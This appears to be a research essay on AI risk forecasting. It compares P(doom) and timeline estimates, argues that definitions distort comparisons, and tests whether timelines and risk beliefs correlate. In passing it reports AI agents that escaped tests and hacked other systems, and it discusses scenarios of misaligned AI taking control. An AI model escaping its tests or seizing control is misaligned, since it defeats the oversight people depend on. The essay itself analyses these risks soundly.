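Narayanan estimates that coding was only about a third of software engineers' work, and that the rest was deciding what to build and testing, delivering and maintaining it. The first row of the table uses his estimate, and the other rows show what happens as AI takes over more of a job.

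| Share of the job AI speeds up | Whole job, if AI is 10 times as fast | Whole job, if AI is instant |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 1.4 times as fast | 1.5 times as fast |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 100 times |
| 100% | 10 times | No limit |

According to The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*, the economists Aghion, Jones and Jones showed that automating most tasks affects growth very differently from automating all of them. Both sides can accept this, but they disagree about whether AI will take over the last few per cent of tasks. Narayanan expects people to keep the tasks that are hard to specify, while Patel expects AI to become better than people at everything.

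His reply works best for physical limits. If doctors need to know how patients are doing after five years, superintelligence can't give them the answer in one year, though it might choose better drugs to test. The reply is weaker for rules and habits, because people can abandon them. The 2025 newsletter says many limits on AI's power "are (and should be)" external, a claim that is partly a recommendation. Narayanan also says a future in which AI owns and runs companies would be dystopian whether or not the AI was aligned. That is a good reason to prevent it, but competition might still push people toward that future, as Kulveit and colleagues fear.

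The distinction between advising and deciding may not last either. The post *is ai as normal technology a misnomer* describes an interview in which Narayanan seemed to foresee human chief executives leaving most big decisions to AI. People who approve whatever an AI recommends do little to slow change.

Bottlenecks also slow benefits more reliably than harms, because a new drug has to pass a trial but a cyberattack doesn't need anyone's approval. The OpenAI and Anthropic agents that hacked other systems had escaped from tests, which counts against the newsletter's claim that risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. Kapoor and Narayanan could count a company's own tests as deployment, but then the decades that hospitals and law firms take to adopt AI would hardly matter for this kind of risk. Narayanan's proposal to regulate full RSI is a better answer, because it applies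 inside the companies.

### What adoption could tell us

Both sides can explain why adoption has been slow so far, so it doesn't settle the argument. In his World Bank slides, Narayanan wrote that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but that it was used in only 0.5–3.5% of work hours. He estimated that this raised labour productivity by 0.125–0.875 percentage points, assuming AI makes those hours about 25% more productive. He attributes the low use to how slowly people change. Patel, who thinks today's AI is worse than people at almost everything, would expect low use until AI improves.

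The more useful evidence comes from work that AI already does well. In September Narayanan wrote that AI was writing nearly all the code for many software teams. They released software moderately faster, but it wasn't clear that users were better off. This fits the first row of the table quite well.

Science looks similar. *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) reports on a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech that included a survey of 637 researchers. They said AI saved them about seven hours a week, but nearly half had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) found that reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's use of ChatGPT for science. In its survey, 98% of respondents expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, though this reflects scientists' hopes more than what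 has happened.

Progress in AI research itself fits the faster view better. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's benchmark scores improved as much in the past year as they previously would have in two. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI help, with substantial uncertainty. If so, AI help made progress about 1.8 times as fast, which is what the formula gives if AI did 44% of the work instantly and none of the rest. Bottlenecks therefore still seem to matter, even inside an AI company. Anthropic commissioned METR's report and removed the evidence METR found most useful, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly.

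Future results could separate the two sides more clearly:

| What to measure | If the bottlenecks hold | If AI removes them |
|---|---|---|
| Time from a new ability to wide use at work | Stays at many years | Gets much shorter as AI improves |
| Backlog of untested scientific ideas | Keeps growing | Shrinks as automated laboratories catch up |
| AI's effect on the pace of AI research | Levels off while people choose and check the work | Keeps rising |
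| Companies run almost entirely by AI | Stay rare or depend on hidden human work | Take business from ordinary companies |

Reliability should give an early sign, because a business can't hand over a task if it can't predict when the AI will fail. An agent with 70% accuracy might always succeed at the same 70% of tasks, or it might fail at any task 30% of the time. Narayanan's team found that over about two years, accuracy rose dramatically while reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points. Williams's task-length figures have the same limitation, since they count tasks that AI completes only half the time. If reliability starts to catch up and adoption still doesn't speed up, that would be strong evidence for Kapoor and Narayanan's view.

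A scenario that Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 for the years up to 2026 suggests that AI can advance as expected without changing society as expected. Kapoor and Narayanan call its predictions about the technology "eerily accurate", but say that its predictions about society were wrong overall, even about the direction of change, as Kokotajlo has conceded.

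## How many exceptions disappear once people use the same terms?

Narayanan's timelines can look very short or very long, depending on what "AGI" means. Risk estimates also depend heavily on definitions, and Scott Alexander's are an example. He worked on *AI 2027*, so most readers would expect him to hold the "soon, hard, fast, dangerous" package of views. In June 2026, after someone misinterpreted his beliefs, he published *My AI Opinions*, a list of separate estimates with a definition for nearly every one.

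### One person, six risk estimates

Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045.

His next milestone is the "point of no return", after which people would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate humanity. The AI might be powerful enough to kill everyone at once, or it might run so much of the government and economy that people could no longer change course. He gives a 25% chance that this point comes less than three years after AGI, 50% within ten years and 75% within 50.

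He thinks there is a 20% chance that the first AIs past that point will want to eliminate humanity. If they don't, he sees a further 30% chance that human potential is permanently curtailed in some other way. The AIs might be partly misaligned, they might serve a regime with abhorrent values, or a nuclear war or engineered plague might strike on the way to superintelligence. Once AI passes the point of no return, the chance of permanent loss of either kind is therefore:

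0.20 + 0.80 × 0.30 = 44%

The risk by a particular date is lower, because AI may not have got that far. If AGI arrives by 2034 and the gap is under ten years, AI passes the point of no return by 2044. If the date and the gap are independent, the chance of elimination by 2044 is at least:

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.20 = 5%

It is "at least" 5% because AI could also reach the point of no return by 2044 in other ways, such as AGI in 2027 followed by a gap of 15 years. His figures also set an upper limit. AGI by 2034 followed by a gap of under 50 years has a 37.5% chance (0.5 × 0.75), and AGI between 2034 and 2045 followed by a gap of under ten years has a 12.5% chance (0.25 × 0.5). Every way of reaching the point of no return by 2044 falls into one of these two cases, so the chance of reaching it by then is between 25% and 50%, and the chance of elimination is between 5% and 10%. Adding his two medians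 gives 2044, which is the earliest date by which the chance of passing the point of no return could be 50%, but his figures also allow a later date.

The date and the gap probably aren't independent. Alexander gives recursive self-improvement as a reason to expect both an earlier AGI and a shorter gap. If early arrival and short gaps tend to go together, the true figure is higher than 5%.

All these dates assume no international pause on AI research. Alexander gives a 15% chance that talks would succeed if the US decided today that it wanted a pause and approached China, a scenario he considers a "crazy hypothetical" under the Trump administration. He forecasts a 40% chance that the two countries will agree to a well-designed pause before the point of no return, and thinks a good pause could provide 20 to 50 more years. If every such pause delayed the point of no return past 2044, and pauses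 were equally likely in safe and dangerous worlds, the minimum would fall from 5% to 3%.

He also estimates that if companies pursued safety only as far as normal commercial incentives encouraged, there would be a 50% chance that the first AIs past the point of no return would want to eliminate humanity. If the 30% for other losses stayed the same, the total would be 65% (0.50 + 0.50 × 0.30).

| What the figure covers | Result | Label it would earn |
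|---|---|---|
| Elimination by 2044, allowing for a pause | At least 3% | Optimist, close to Adelstein's 2.6% |
| Elimination by 2044, no pause | At least 5% | Short timelines, low risk |
| Any permanent loss by 2044, no pause | At least 11% | Worried, within Hinton's 10–20% |
| Elimination, given the point of no return | 20% | Concerned, like the worried side of the 2023 forecasting debate |
| Any permanent loss, given the point of no return | 44% | Very worried, close to Christiano's 46% |
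| The same, with only commercial incentives for safety | 65% | Doom more likely than not |

Alexander puts his P(doom) at 20%. He considered lowering it to 12% because of the 40% chance of a pause, but decided against it because he thinks a pause is more likely in worlds that would have gone well anyway, and would mostly postpone the danger, perhaps for centuries. His P(doom) therefore covers doom at any future date. He admits he may also be attached to 20% because it sounds neither too high nor too low.

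People will get different impressions of Alexander's views depending on where they read them. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026), he calls the psychologist's public writing on AI "dishonorable". Pinker argues that AI might not be so dangerous. A reader of the letter might well take Alexander for a doomer, but in the June list he gives a 40% chance that the world of 2100 will look like utopia to the people living in it.

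### Four checks

Alexander can look like an optimist or a pessimist without changing his mind about anything. Before accepting that someone else holds an unusual combination of views, it's worth checking:

1. what level of AI the forecast is about;
2. which outcomes count as a catastrophe;
3. what period the estimate covers;
4. whether the risk is conditional, either on someone building the AI or on how people respond to it.

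One of Alexander's readers took his 25% chance of AGI by 2027 to mean that office employment should be collapsing by the end of that year, and offered him a bet. But Alexander defines AGI by what AI can do, and he expects a delay before employers use it. He gives a 25% chance that AI will be doing half of knowledge work within three years of being able to do 90% of it. By his figures, the chance that AI will be doing half of knowledge work by 2030 could be as low as 6% (0.25 × 0.25).

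Disagreements can shrink once people agree on which level of AI they are discussing. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* grew out of a two-day workshop in July 2025, where people from the two camps looked for predictions about the next few years on which they strongly disagreed and, to their surprise, found none. They agreed on a definition of "strong AGI" and that AI would be a fairly normal technology until strong AGI arrived. They still disagreed "wildly" about the long run, so the two sets of views differ in more than terminology.

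The most confusion comes from which outcome an estimate refers to. TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* described that outcome as a "society-ending disaster", while Windows Central's *Anthropic CEO warns 25 percent chance AI threatens job losses* put unemployment in the headline. A person could easily think mass unemployment much more likely than the end of society, so the two reports give very different ideas of how worried Amodei is.

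Paul Christiano's estimates are another example. In 2023 he put the chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete at 46%. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, and the chance of a takeover that kills most people within those ten years at 11%. Quoting only the 11% could make him look like a moderate. More recently, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes him as seeing a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", which could be above or below his earlier 22%.

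The philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of an existential catastrophe includes any outcome in which humanity permanently loses most of its potential. If AI took over the reachable universe but left people to live comfortably in the Solar System, many people wouldn't call that doom, but it could count as an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition. *Low P(x-risk) as the Bailey for Low P(doom)* therefore argues that someone could consistently put P(doom) at 20% and existential risk at 90–98%. Several readers replied that nobody normally uses "existential" so broadly, which is a good reason to ask what a person means by it.

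Even careful wording doesn't guarantee consistent answers. In *2022 AI expert survey results*, researchers' median estimate was 5% for human extinction from AI in general, but 10% for extinction because people fail to control AI, even though the narrower outcome can't be more likely. Different people answered the two questions, and the median fell near the boundary between answers of 5% and 10%, so chance may explain the result. A difference of a few percentage points between two people's estimates may therefore mean very little.

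People tend to drop or shorten the time span when they repeat an estimate. This happened repeatedly to Hubinger's estimate of over 10% "within the next decade". The headline of CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) left out the decade. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026), which criticises people for treating such numbers as scientific, quotes him correctly but then restates the estimate as a greater than 10% chance "by 2030". If a 10% risk were spread evenly over ten years from September 2026, only about 4% would fall before the end of 2030, so the restatement would more than double the near-term risk.

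Estimates that look comparable often cover different periods. *Existential risk from AI survey results* says that most published figures can't be compared directly. For example, Toby Ord's estimate covers the next 100 years, while one by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith stops at 2070 and considers only one type of catastrophe.

Conditions matter most for people who think the outcome depends on what we do. In a discussion of *Michael Nielsen's notes on existential risk*, one commenter gave a 7% chance that any human would be alive in 100 years, but 98% if all AI research stopped. This person thinks AI is very dangerous and doesn't expect much else to kill us. Amodei's warning in January 2026 was also conditional. As Axios reported it, AI would do "civilization-level damage" without smart and speedy intervention. The warning doesn't include how likely that intervention is, so it can't be turned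 into a P(doom).

Estimates that pass these checks may still not be comparable. *Stop talking about p(doom)* points out that people may give either the probability their own reasoning suggests or the one they reach after allowing for other people's views. Robins's 31% and 2.76% differ in this way, although both are for the same outcome by the same date.

### Which exceptions survive

The table applies the checks to one person or group from each kind of exception. "Weakened" means that part of the unusual combination disappears once people use the same terms, and "undecidable" means that the person or group hasn't said enough to tell.

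| Who | Claimed exception | What the checks find | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Powerful AI soon, but low risk | His 25% isn't low, and it has no precise outcome or time span | Weakened |
| Matthew Adelstein | Superintelligence soon, but low risk | His 2.6% covers only misaligned AI, and he gives no near date for superintelligence | Undecidable |
| Steven Byrnes | LLMs fall short, but disaster comes anyway | He names a different type of AI, a clear outcome and a rough date | Confirmed |
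| Sceptical forecasters | Slow change, but large long-run risk | Their 30% covers 1,000 years and includes misery as well as extinction | Weakened |
| Toby Ord | Alignment is hard, but society copes | His 10% already allows for society's response, which seems to remove only about half of the risk | Weakened |
| Andrew Critch | People keep control of the first AGIs, but die out anyway | He gives an outcome, dates and unconditional figures | Confirmed |
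| Kapoor and Narayanan | AI advances fast, but society changes slowly | They expect humanlike AI late, and they give no risk figure | Weakened |

Two of the seven exceptions, Byrnes and Critch, are unchanged once people use the same terms. Both are unusual mainly in how they expect AI to kill everyone. The checks hardly affect their views, because you can understand a claim about causes without comparing anyone's percentages.

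Claims that pair a date with a surprisingly low or high probability hold up much less well. They need a date and a probability for the same level of AI, with a stated outcome and period, and people rarely give both. Adelstein would only need to add when he expects superintelligence. Even if he expected it soon, whether his view was an exception would depend on which outcomes counted. In *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, he writes that most of the value at stake will be lost through futures that are merely much worse than they could have been, and some of those might be existential catastrophes by Bostrom's definition.

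A weakened exception can still contain an unusual view. Amodei's risk figure isn't low, but he departs from the worried package on alignment and society's response. The result for Kapoor and Narayanan depends on how AGI is defined. I took it to mean humanlike AI because that's closer to how their opponents use the term, but someone who preferred the economic meaning could reasonably mark them as confirmed.

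The checks can also reveal an exception that nobody had claimed. Alexander meets the working test, which requires departures from the package on two cruxes besides timelines, even though his 50% chance of AGI by 2034 and P(doom) of 20% make him look like a slightly calmer member of the *AI 2027* team. He expects a slower takeoff than the one in the package. His median is four years from AGI to AI that is obviously smarter than the greatest human geniuses in 90% of fields, though he gives a 25% chance that it takes less than a year. He is also more optimistic about alignment than most people who think about AI safety. His 15% chance of talks with China fits the usual pessimism about society's response, but his 40% chance of an eventual pause is more hopeful.

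So his position is mixed, although he isn't very sure of the part about alignment. He suspects he is optimistic because he doesn't understand the techniques well enough to see their flaws.

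## What can a few exceptions show about independence?

Steven Byrnes, Andrew Critch and Scott Alexander each hold a combination of views that remains unusual once people define their terms. A few exceptions can't show that beliefs about AI risk don't depend on each other, partly because "depend" has several meanings.

### Three meanings of dependence

One belief can depend on another logically, statistically or causally. If the dependence is logical, nobody can accept one belief and reject the other without contradicting themselves. If it is statistical, people in some group who hold one tend to hold the other. If it is causal, people hold the first because they hold the second, so changing their minds about the second would tend to change their minds about the first.

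A single coherent exception refutes the claim that one view logically requires another. Byrnes doubts that LLMs can become superintelligent but still expects disaster, so doubting LLMs doesn't commit anyone to rating the risk low. The exception has to be coherent, since people can contradict themselves without noticing, but it doesn't have to be real. Cleo, the invented person who thinks alignment will probably fail but trusts society to cope, refutes such a claim as well as a real person would. The advantage of a real person is that critics have had a chance to look for contradictions in their views.

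The one logical link between timelines and risk estimates is that a long timeline limits how high a near-term risk estimate can be. AI of a certain level can't cause a catastrophe by 2040 if nobody has built it by then, so someone who gives it a 5% chance of arriving by 2040 can't consistently put the risk from it by that date above 5%. A short timeline doesn't set a minimum, so someone who is certain that superintelligence will arrive next year can consistently put the risk anywhere from 0% to 100%.

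We can learn much less from exceptions about the other two kinds of dependence. If most people with short timelines rate the risk high, a single exception barely changes the pattern. A causal link can also exist in someone who looks like an exception, if something else outweighs it. For example, Liam Robins gave a low estimate in 2025 only because he deferred to other people, while his own analysis pointed to a much higher risk.

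### Twenty exceptions among a hundred people

Suppose we ask 100 people about AI. Half have short timelines and half rate the risk high. If the two beliefs were independent, we would expect 25 people in each cell of the table below. Instead we find this:

| | High risk | Low risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short timelines | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Long timelines | 10 | 40 | 50 |

Twenty people break the pattern, which is enough to fill a conference panel several times over. But the beliefs still go together strongly. If you know that someone has short timelines, the chance that they rate the risk high is 80%, compared with 20% for someone with long timelines. The usual measure of such a link is the correlation, which is 0 if there is no link and 1 if there are no exceptions:

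(40 × 40 − 10 × 10) / √(50 × 50 × 50 × 50) = 1,500 / 2,500 = 0.6

When both questions split the group in half, as here, the formula simplifies to:

correlation = 1 − 2 × (share of people who are exceptions)

The correlation would be zero only if half the group were exceptions. At 0.25, the weakest correlation Field counted as a link when looking for clusters, 37 or 38 people in every 100 would be exceptions. So a link can be real even if the list of exceptions is long. To find out how strong the link is, you also need to know how many people fit the pattern.

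### Why public exceptions can't be counted

It's hard to count the people who fit the pattern, because they attract little attention. A researcher who expects superintelligence soon and is terrified of it surprises no one, but a philosophy blogger who reads the case for near-certain doom and puts the probability at 2.6% gets invited onto a podcast called *Doom Debates*.

Suppose half of the 20 exceptions in the invented group become publicly known for their views, but only 5% of the other 80 people do. We would then hear about ten exceptions and four people who fit the pattern. Among those 14, the correlation would be 1 − 2 × 10/14, or −0.43. Anyone who judged by the well-known people would conclude that short timelines go with low risk, although in the whole group they go with high risk.

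A survey avoids this problem if it reaches people whether or not their views are unusual. The most direct measurement is *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, which covers 59 people due to attend a 2026 summit on existential risk, who answered in February before it took place. The survey defined AGI as AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2033 and a 25% chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100.

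The correlation between the AGI date and the risk was −0.25. Later dates tended to go with lower risk, as the usual packages suggest, but the link is weak. It is also uncertain, because there were only 59 people. If they were a random sample, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.48 to zero.

Differences in how respondents interpreted the questions may have made the link between their views look weaker than it is. One respondent put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment. Another didn't count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it. Two people with the same expectations about the future could therefore give very different probabilities. Several also said they gave later dates for AGI because the definition included physical work, and these adjustments probably varied from person to person.

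The choice of people matters more, because a strong link in the whole population can almost vanish among people who joined a field because they were worried. A reader of the survey pointed out that someone who thinks AGI is very far away is less likely to become an AI safety leader. The same is true of someone who thinks AI is safe. If the safety field recruited everyone in the invented group of 100 except the 40 with long timelines and low risk estimates, the other cells would hold 40, 10 and 10 people, and the correlation between short timelines and high risk estimates would fall from 0.6 to −0.2. If the field also recruited four of those 40, the correlation would be about 0.09.

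Other readers objected that the summit's organisers had invited people mainly from one intellectual community. One guessed that this community represents about 30% of thinking about AI safety and existential risk, and complained that its members had been given influential memos. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered the survey before reading them. Either way, the correlation was found in this group and may be quite different in another.

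Respondents' timelines were more closely related to what they wanted done. Those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards spending more on preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned substantially towards spending less. A person's timelines may therefore be a better guide to their priorities than to their P(doom).

### How strong links can cancel out

If a good survey of a broad group found no correlation at all, the beliefs could still be strongly linked. Suppose that 50 people expect LLMs to reach superintelligence and another 50 expect it to take a new design:

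| | Short timelines, high risk | Short, low | Long, high | Long, low | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expect LLMs to get there | 20 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 0.6 |
| Expect a new design | 5 | 20 | 20 | 5 | −0.6 |
| Everyone | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 0 |

The numbers are invented, but it's easy to think of reasons for them. Among people who expect LLMs to lead to advanced AI, an early date leaves less time for alignment research, so short timelines go with high risk. Among people who expect a new design, those who think it will come soon may picture a modest change to LLMs that today's alignment methods can handle, while those who think it is decades away may picture something very different, for which nobody has any methods.

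In this example, every pair of beliefs has a correlation of zero. Each group has 25 people with short timelines and 25 who rate the risk high, so knowing which design someone expects doesn't help you guess their timeline or their risk rating. But if you know any two of their answers, you can guess the third correctly 80% of the time. Someone who looked only for correlations between pairs of answers, as Field did, would find no clusters here.

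Combining groups can also create a correlation that neither group has. Suppose that 80% of people in one community of 50 have short timelines and 80% rate the risk high, while in another community of 50 only 20% hold each belief. Within each community, the two beliefs are unrelated. Among all 100 people, 34 hold both beliefs, 16 have only short timelines, 16 only rate the risk high, and 34 hold neither belief. This gives a correlation of 0.36, which comes entirely from the difference between the communities.

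Real communities do differ in this way. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in spring 2026 the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel expected AGI in 2050, if it comes this century. That is 17 years later than the median safety leader expected it. The two surveys defined AGI differently, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. LEAP's experts also estimated a much lower risk of catastrophe, though the surveys asked about different outcomes. Pooling the two groups would probably show a stronger link between timelines and risk than the safety leaders' −0.25, but it wouldn't show whether the link came from people's reasoning or from the communities they belong to.

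### An unusual package can be tightly bound

Byrnes is a statistical exception, because few people who doubt LLMs are as worried as he is. But his views on all four cruxes are closely connected, because one belief shapes them all. He expects superintelligence to come from a brain-like design that nobody has found yet. This makes him uncertain about timelines and leads him to expect a very fast takeoff. It also makes him doubt that today's alignment methods will carry over and that governments can prevent disaster by watching data centres.

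If Byrnes became convinced that the next design would need as much computing power as today's LLMs, he would have to reconsider his views on both takeoff and regulation. Many people with conventional views are probably less consistent than he is, since someone can pick up the "soon, hard, fast, dangerous" package from friends without seeing how its parts are connected.

A combination can therefore be rare because the belief behind it is rare. If one person in 50 shared Byrnes's view of the next design, and all of them drew the same conclusions from it, they would look like a few exceptions in a survey, even though their beliefs depended completely on each other.

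His overall risk estimate depends less on this belief than his views on the cruxes do, because he would still be worried if LLMs could reach AGI. Someone who looked only at his P(doom) might wrongly conclude that his view of the design didn't matter much to him.

### Links inside one mind

Correlations compare different people. You can also ask one person how their risk estimate would change if AI came sooner, which shows whether their beliefs about timing and risk are connected.

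Two people had such an exchange in 2022 in the comments on *Why I'm Optimistic About Near-Term AI Risk*. The post predicted that companies would build specialised tools rather than dangerous agents, and expressed no worry about the next 10–20 years. One commenter basically agreed. Another was surprised and asked how likely an existential catastrophe would be if transformative AI arrived within ten years, and put it at about 25% themselves. The first commenter said maybe 20%. Both said their figure was higher than their overall estimate. The first also said they "definitely" didn't think ten-year timelines were safer than longer ones.

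So someone can sound optimistic about the next decade and still think that AI would be more dangerous if it arrived early. This commenter was calm because they expected AI to take longer.

A comparison with someone's overall estimate can overstate the link, though, because that estimate includes the possibility that powerful AI never arrives. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimates of extinction from AI by 2100 when they assumed that AGI or transformative AI would arrive by 2070, according to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*. Suppose a forecaster gives such AI a 25% chance of arriving by 2070 and thinks AI could cause extinction this century only if it does. Assuming that it arrives by then would quadruple their estimate, even if they thought the arrival date made no difference to how dangerous the AI was.

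It is better to compare an early arrival with a late one. The LEAP panel came close to doing this in May and June 2026. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant by 2030. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's estimates of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years:

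| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Rapid progress makes a catastrophe by 2100 five times as likely, partly because dangerous AI would have more years to do damage. Suppose powerful AI arrives in 2030 if progress is rapid. If progress is slow, it has a 75% chance of arriving in 2060 and otherwise doesn't arrive this century. If it is equally dangerous in every year after it arrives, there are 70 years of danger with rapid progress and an average of 30 (0.75 × 40) with slow progress. That would make the risk only about 2.3 times as high.

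The rest probably reflects a belief that fast progress is dangerous in itself. In their written explanations, optimists and pessimists agreed that fast progress leaves less time for policy and society to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before a catastrophe on that scale. Someone who expects governments to respond this way has reason to see a weaker link between speed and danger.

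The experts also linked rapid progress to other harms. They expected it to raise losses from cybercrime in 2031 from $46 billion to $70 billion. They gave a roughly 25% chance that two of today's eight largest democracies would become authoritarian by 2040 if progress was rapid. Without assuming rapid progress, they expected little change in the number of authoritarian states among the ten largest economies.

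These links don't guarantee a correlation across people. Take two more invented forecasters, who both think that AI is twice as dangerous if it arrives within ten years:

| | Chance AI comes within ten years | Risk if it does | Risk if it comes later | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dan | 80% | 10% | 5% | 9% |
| Fay | 20% | 40% | 20% | 24% |

Dan has shorter timelines and a lower estimate of overall risk, so a survey of the two would suggest that short timelines go with optimism, even though each of them would become more worried on learning that AI was coming soon. Their risk estimates differ because of something else, such as how hard they think alignment is. This could be one reason the correlation among safety leaders is so weak even though experts see a large difference between slow and rapid progress.

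### Did risk estimates rise when timelines shortened?

If timelines influence people's risk estimates, then people who shorten their timelines should become more worried, unless something else offsets it. Following the same people over time is a better test than comparing different people, because a person's temperament and friends mostly stay the same. Many forecasters shortened their timelines in 2026, so that year should have been a good opportunity to run this test.

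*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, 2026) reports one of the clearest changes. Kokotajlo and Lifland forecast when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for that work. Between the start of the year and April, Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. In July, Wiblin (2026) said in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that his timelines to AGI had shortened by about a year, which he thought was fairly typical of people who follow the subject closely. He also quoted Paul Christiano, who wrote in March that timelines of 1–4 years fit existing trends.

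Matching risk estimates are much harder to find. Kokotajlo's update gives the new dates and the reasons for them, mainly that AI was getting better at coding faster than expected, but doesn't revisit the danger. In an interview released in July, Kokotajlo put the chance of things going horribly wrong at 70%. Hamamoto (2026) explains in a column for the company TIMEWELL that Kokotajlo meant a very large catastrophe in which AI takes control, although many people took him to mean extinction. This single figure can't show whether his estimate had changed.

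Christiano's recent warning about losing control is too vague to compare with his 2023 estimates. Wiblin didn't give a number in July, but he did become more willing to restrict AI research. He had been ambivalent about slowing it down and had decided not to sign the 2023 letter calling for a pause. His policy views moved in the direction you would expect, but people can change their minds about policy without changing their P(doom), as Amodei's case shows.

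The AI Futures Project's next update shows that two cruxes can move in directions that offset each other. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the group's timelines became slightly shorter again. The group also changed its model to allow for the time it takes to train a new AI before anyone can benefit from better software, which made very fast takeoffs less likely. Someone who accepts the usual package should be more worried by an earlier arrival and less worried by a slower takeoff, so even comparable risk estimates from before and after the update might have shown little change.

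Robins is the best individual case, because he published estimates for the same list of beliefs about a year apart. His P(doom) rose from 3.38% in mid-2025, slightly after his 2.76% estimate, to 17.42% in 2026. This looks like a dramatic response to a year of rapid progress, but most of it isn't. The risk from his own analysis, before he allowed for other people's opinions, rose only from 37.5% to 42.2%. The rest came from how he made that allowance. In 2025 he multiplied his own figure by 0.09. In 2026 he took an average that gave 60% of the weight to superforecasters, whose median estimate was 0.88%, and 40% to his own analysis. Applying the new method to his old analysis gives:

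0.6 × 0.88% + 0.4 × 37.5% = 15.5%

So about 12 of the 14 percentage points came from the change of method and only about two from new beliefs about AI.

Those new beliefs didn't all move in the same direction either. Robins was already confident that AGI would arrive by 2040, and the year's progress reinforced this. He became less hopeful that intelligence brings moral goodness, because increasingly capable systems had done things they admitted were wrong. His view of how hard it is to align superintelligence stayed the same. But he became more optimistic that people would stop a misaligned AI, because visible incidents had been getting attention from companies and governments. He also roughly doubled his estimate of the chance of a close call with doom, from about 7% to 15%. His timelines had little room to shorten, so his case is a weak test of whether shorter timelines raise risk estimates.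 It is better evidence that the same year's events can make a person more worried about one crux and less about another.

The LEAP panel followed far more people. In summer 2025, and again in April and May 2026, its members rated how much AI would matter by 2040 on a scale where electricity is level 8, agriculture is level 9 and the rise of humans is level 10. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. This compares the same people before and after, but expecting AI to matter more isn't the same as expecting it sooner, and the institute didn't report a matching change in risk estimates.

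Robins writes that superforecasters' risk estimates in the 2026 survey were higher than in earlier waves, but he doesn't give the earlier figures. The 2022 tournament offers a rough comparison, with a similar definition of catastrophe but a different group of superforecasters:

| Superforecasters' median for an AI catastrophe | 2022 tournament | 2026 panel |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.01% | 0.1% |
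| By 2100 | 2.13% | 2.4% |

The near-term estimate is ten times as high, even though half the time before 2030 has passed, while the estimate for the century is almost the same. If the two groups are comparable, superforecasters may mostly have come to expect a catastrophe sooner, without thinking it much more likely overall. You would expect this from people who think the date affects when a catastrophe might happen more than whether it does. But this is only weak evidence, because the near-term figures are tiny and the difference may come from who was on the panel.

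A better test would be to ask the same people about timelines, takeoff, alignment, society's response and risk, then ask them again a year later using the same definitions. They should also give separate estimates of the risk if AI arrives early and if it arrives late. Otherwise, a rise in their estimates of the risk by 2100 might only mean that they expect more years of powerful AI before then.

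The average change wouldn't be enough to show that one view depends on the other, because events such as the Hugging Face incident can affect both timelines and risk estimates. It would be more informative to check whether the people who shortened their timelines most also raised their risk estimates most. Even this wouldn't fully prove that one change caused the other, since the same news can shift both views more in some people than in others. Asking people to explain each change, as Robins did, would help.

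The effect may be too small to notice in one person. Suppose a forecaster accepts the LEAP experts' figures of 2% and 10% and shifts 10 percentage points of probability from slow progress to rapid progress. Their risk estimate for the century should then rise by only 0.8 percentage points (0.1 × 8), which could easily disappear when they round their answer.

A panel could reveal a pattern that individual cases can't. A sample of roughly 125 people has a good chance of detecting a correlation of 0.25, and LEAP has more than twice as many who answered both times. But about three quarters of its participants moved by no more than one level on the scale, so much of the evidence would come from the people who changed their minds substantially. If LEAP asks its 2026 risk questions again, it can use the first answers as a baseline.
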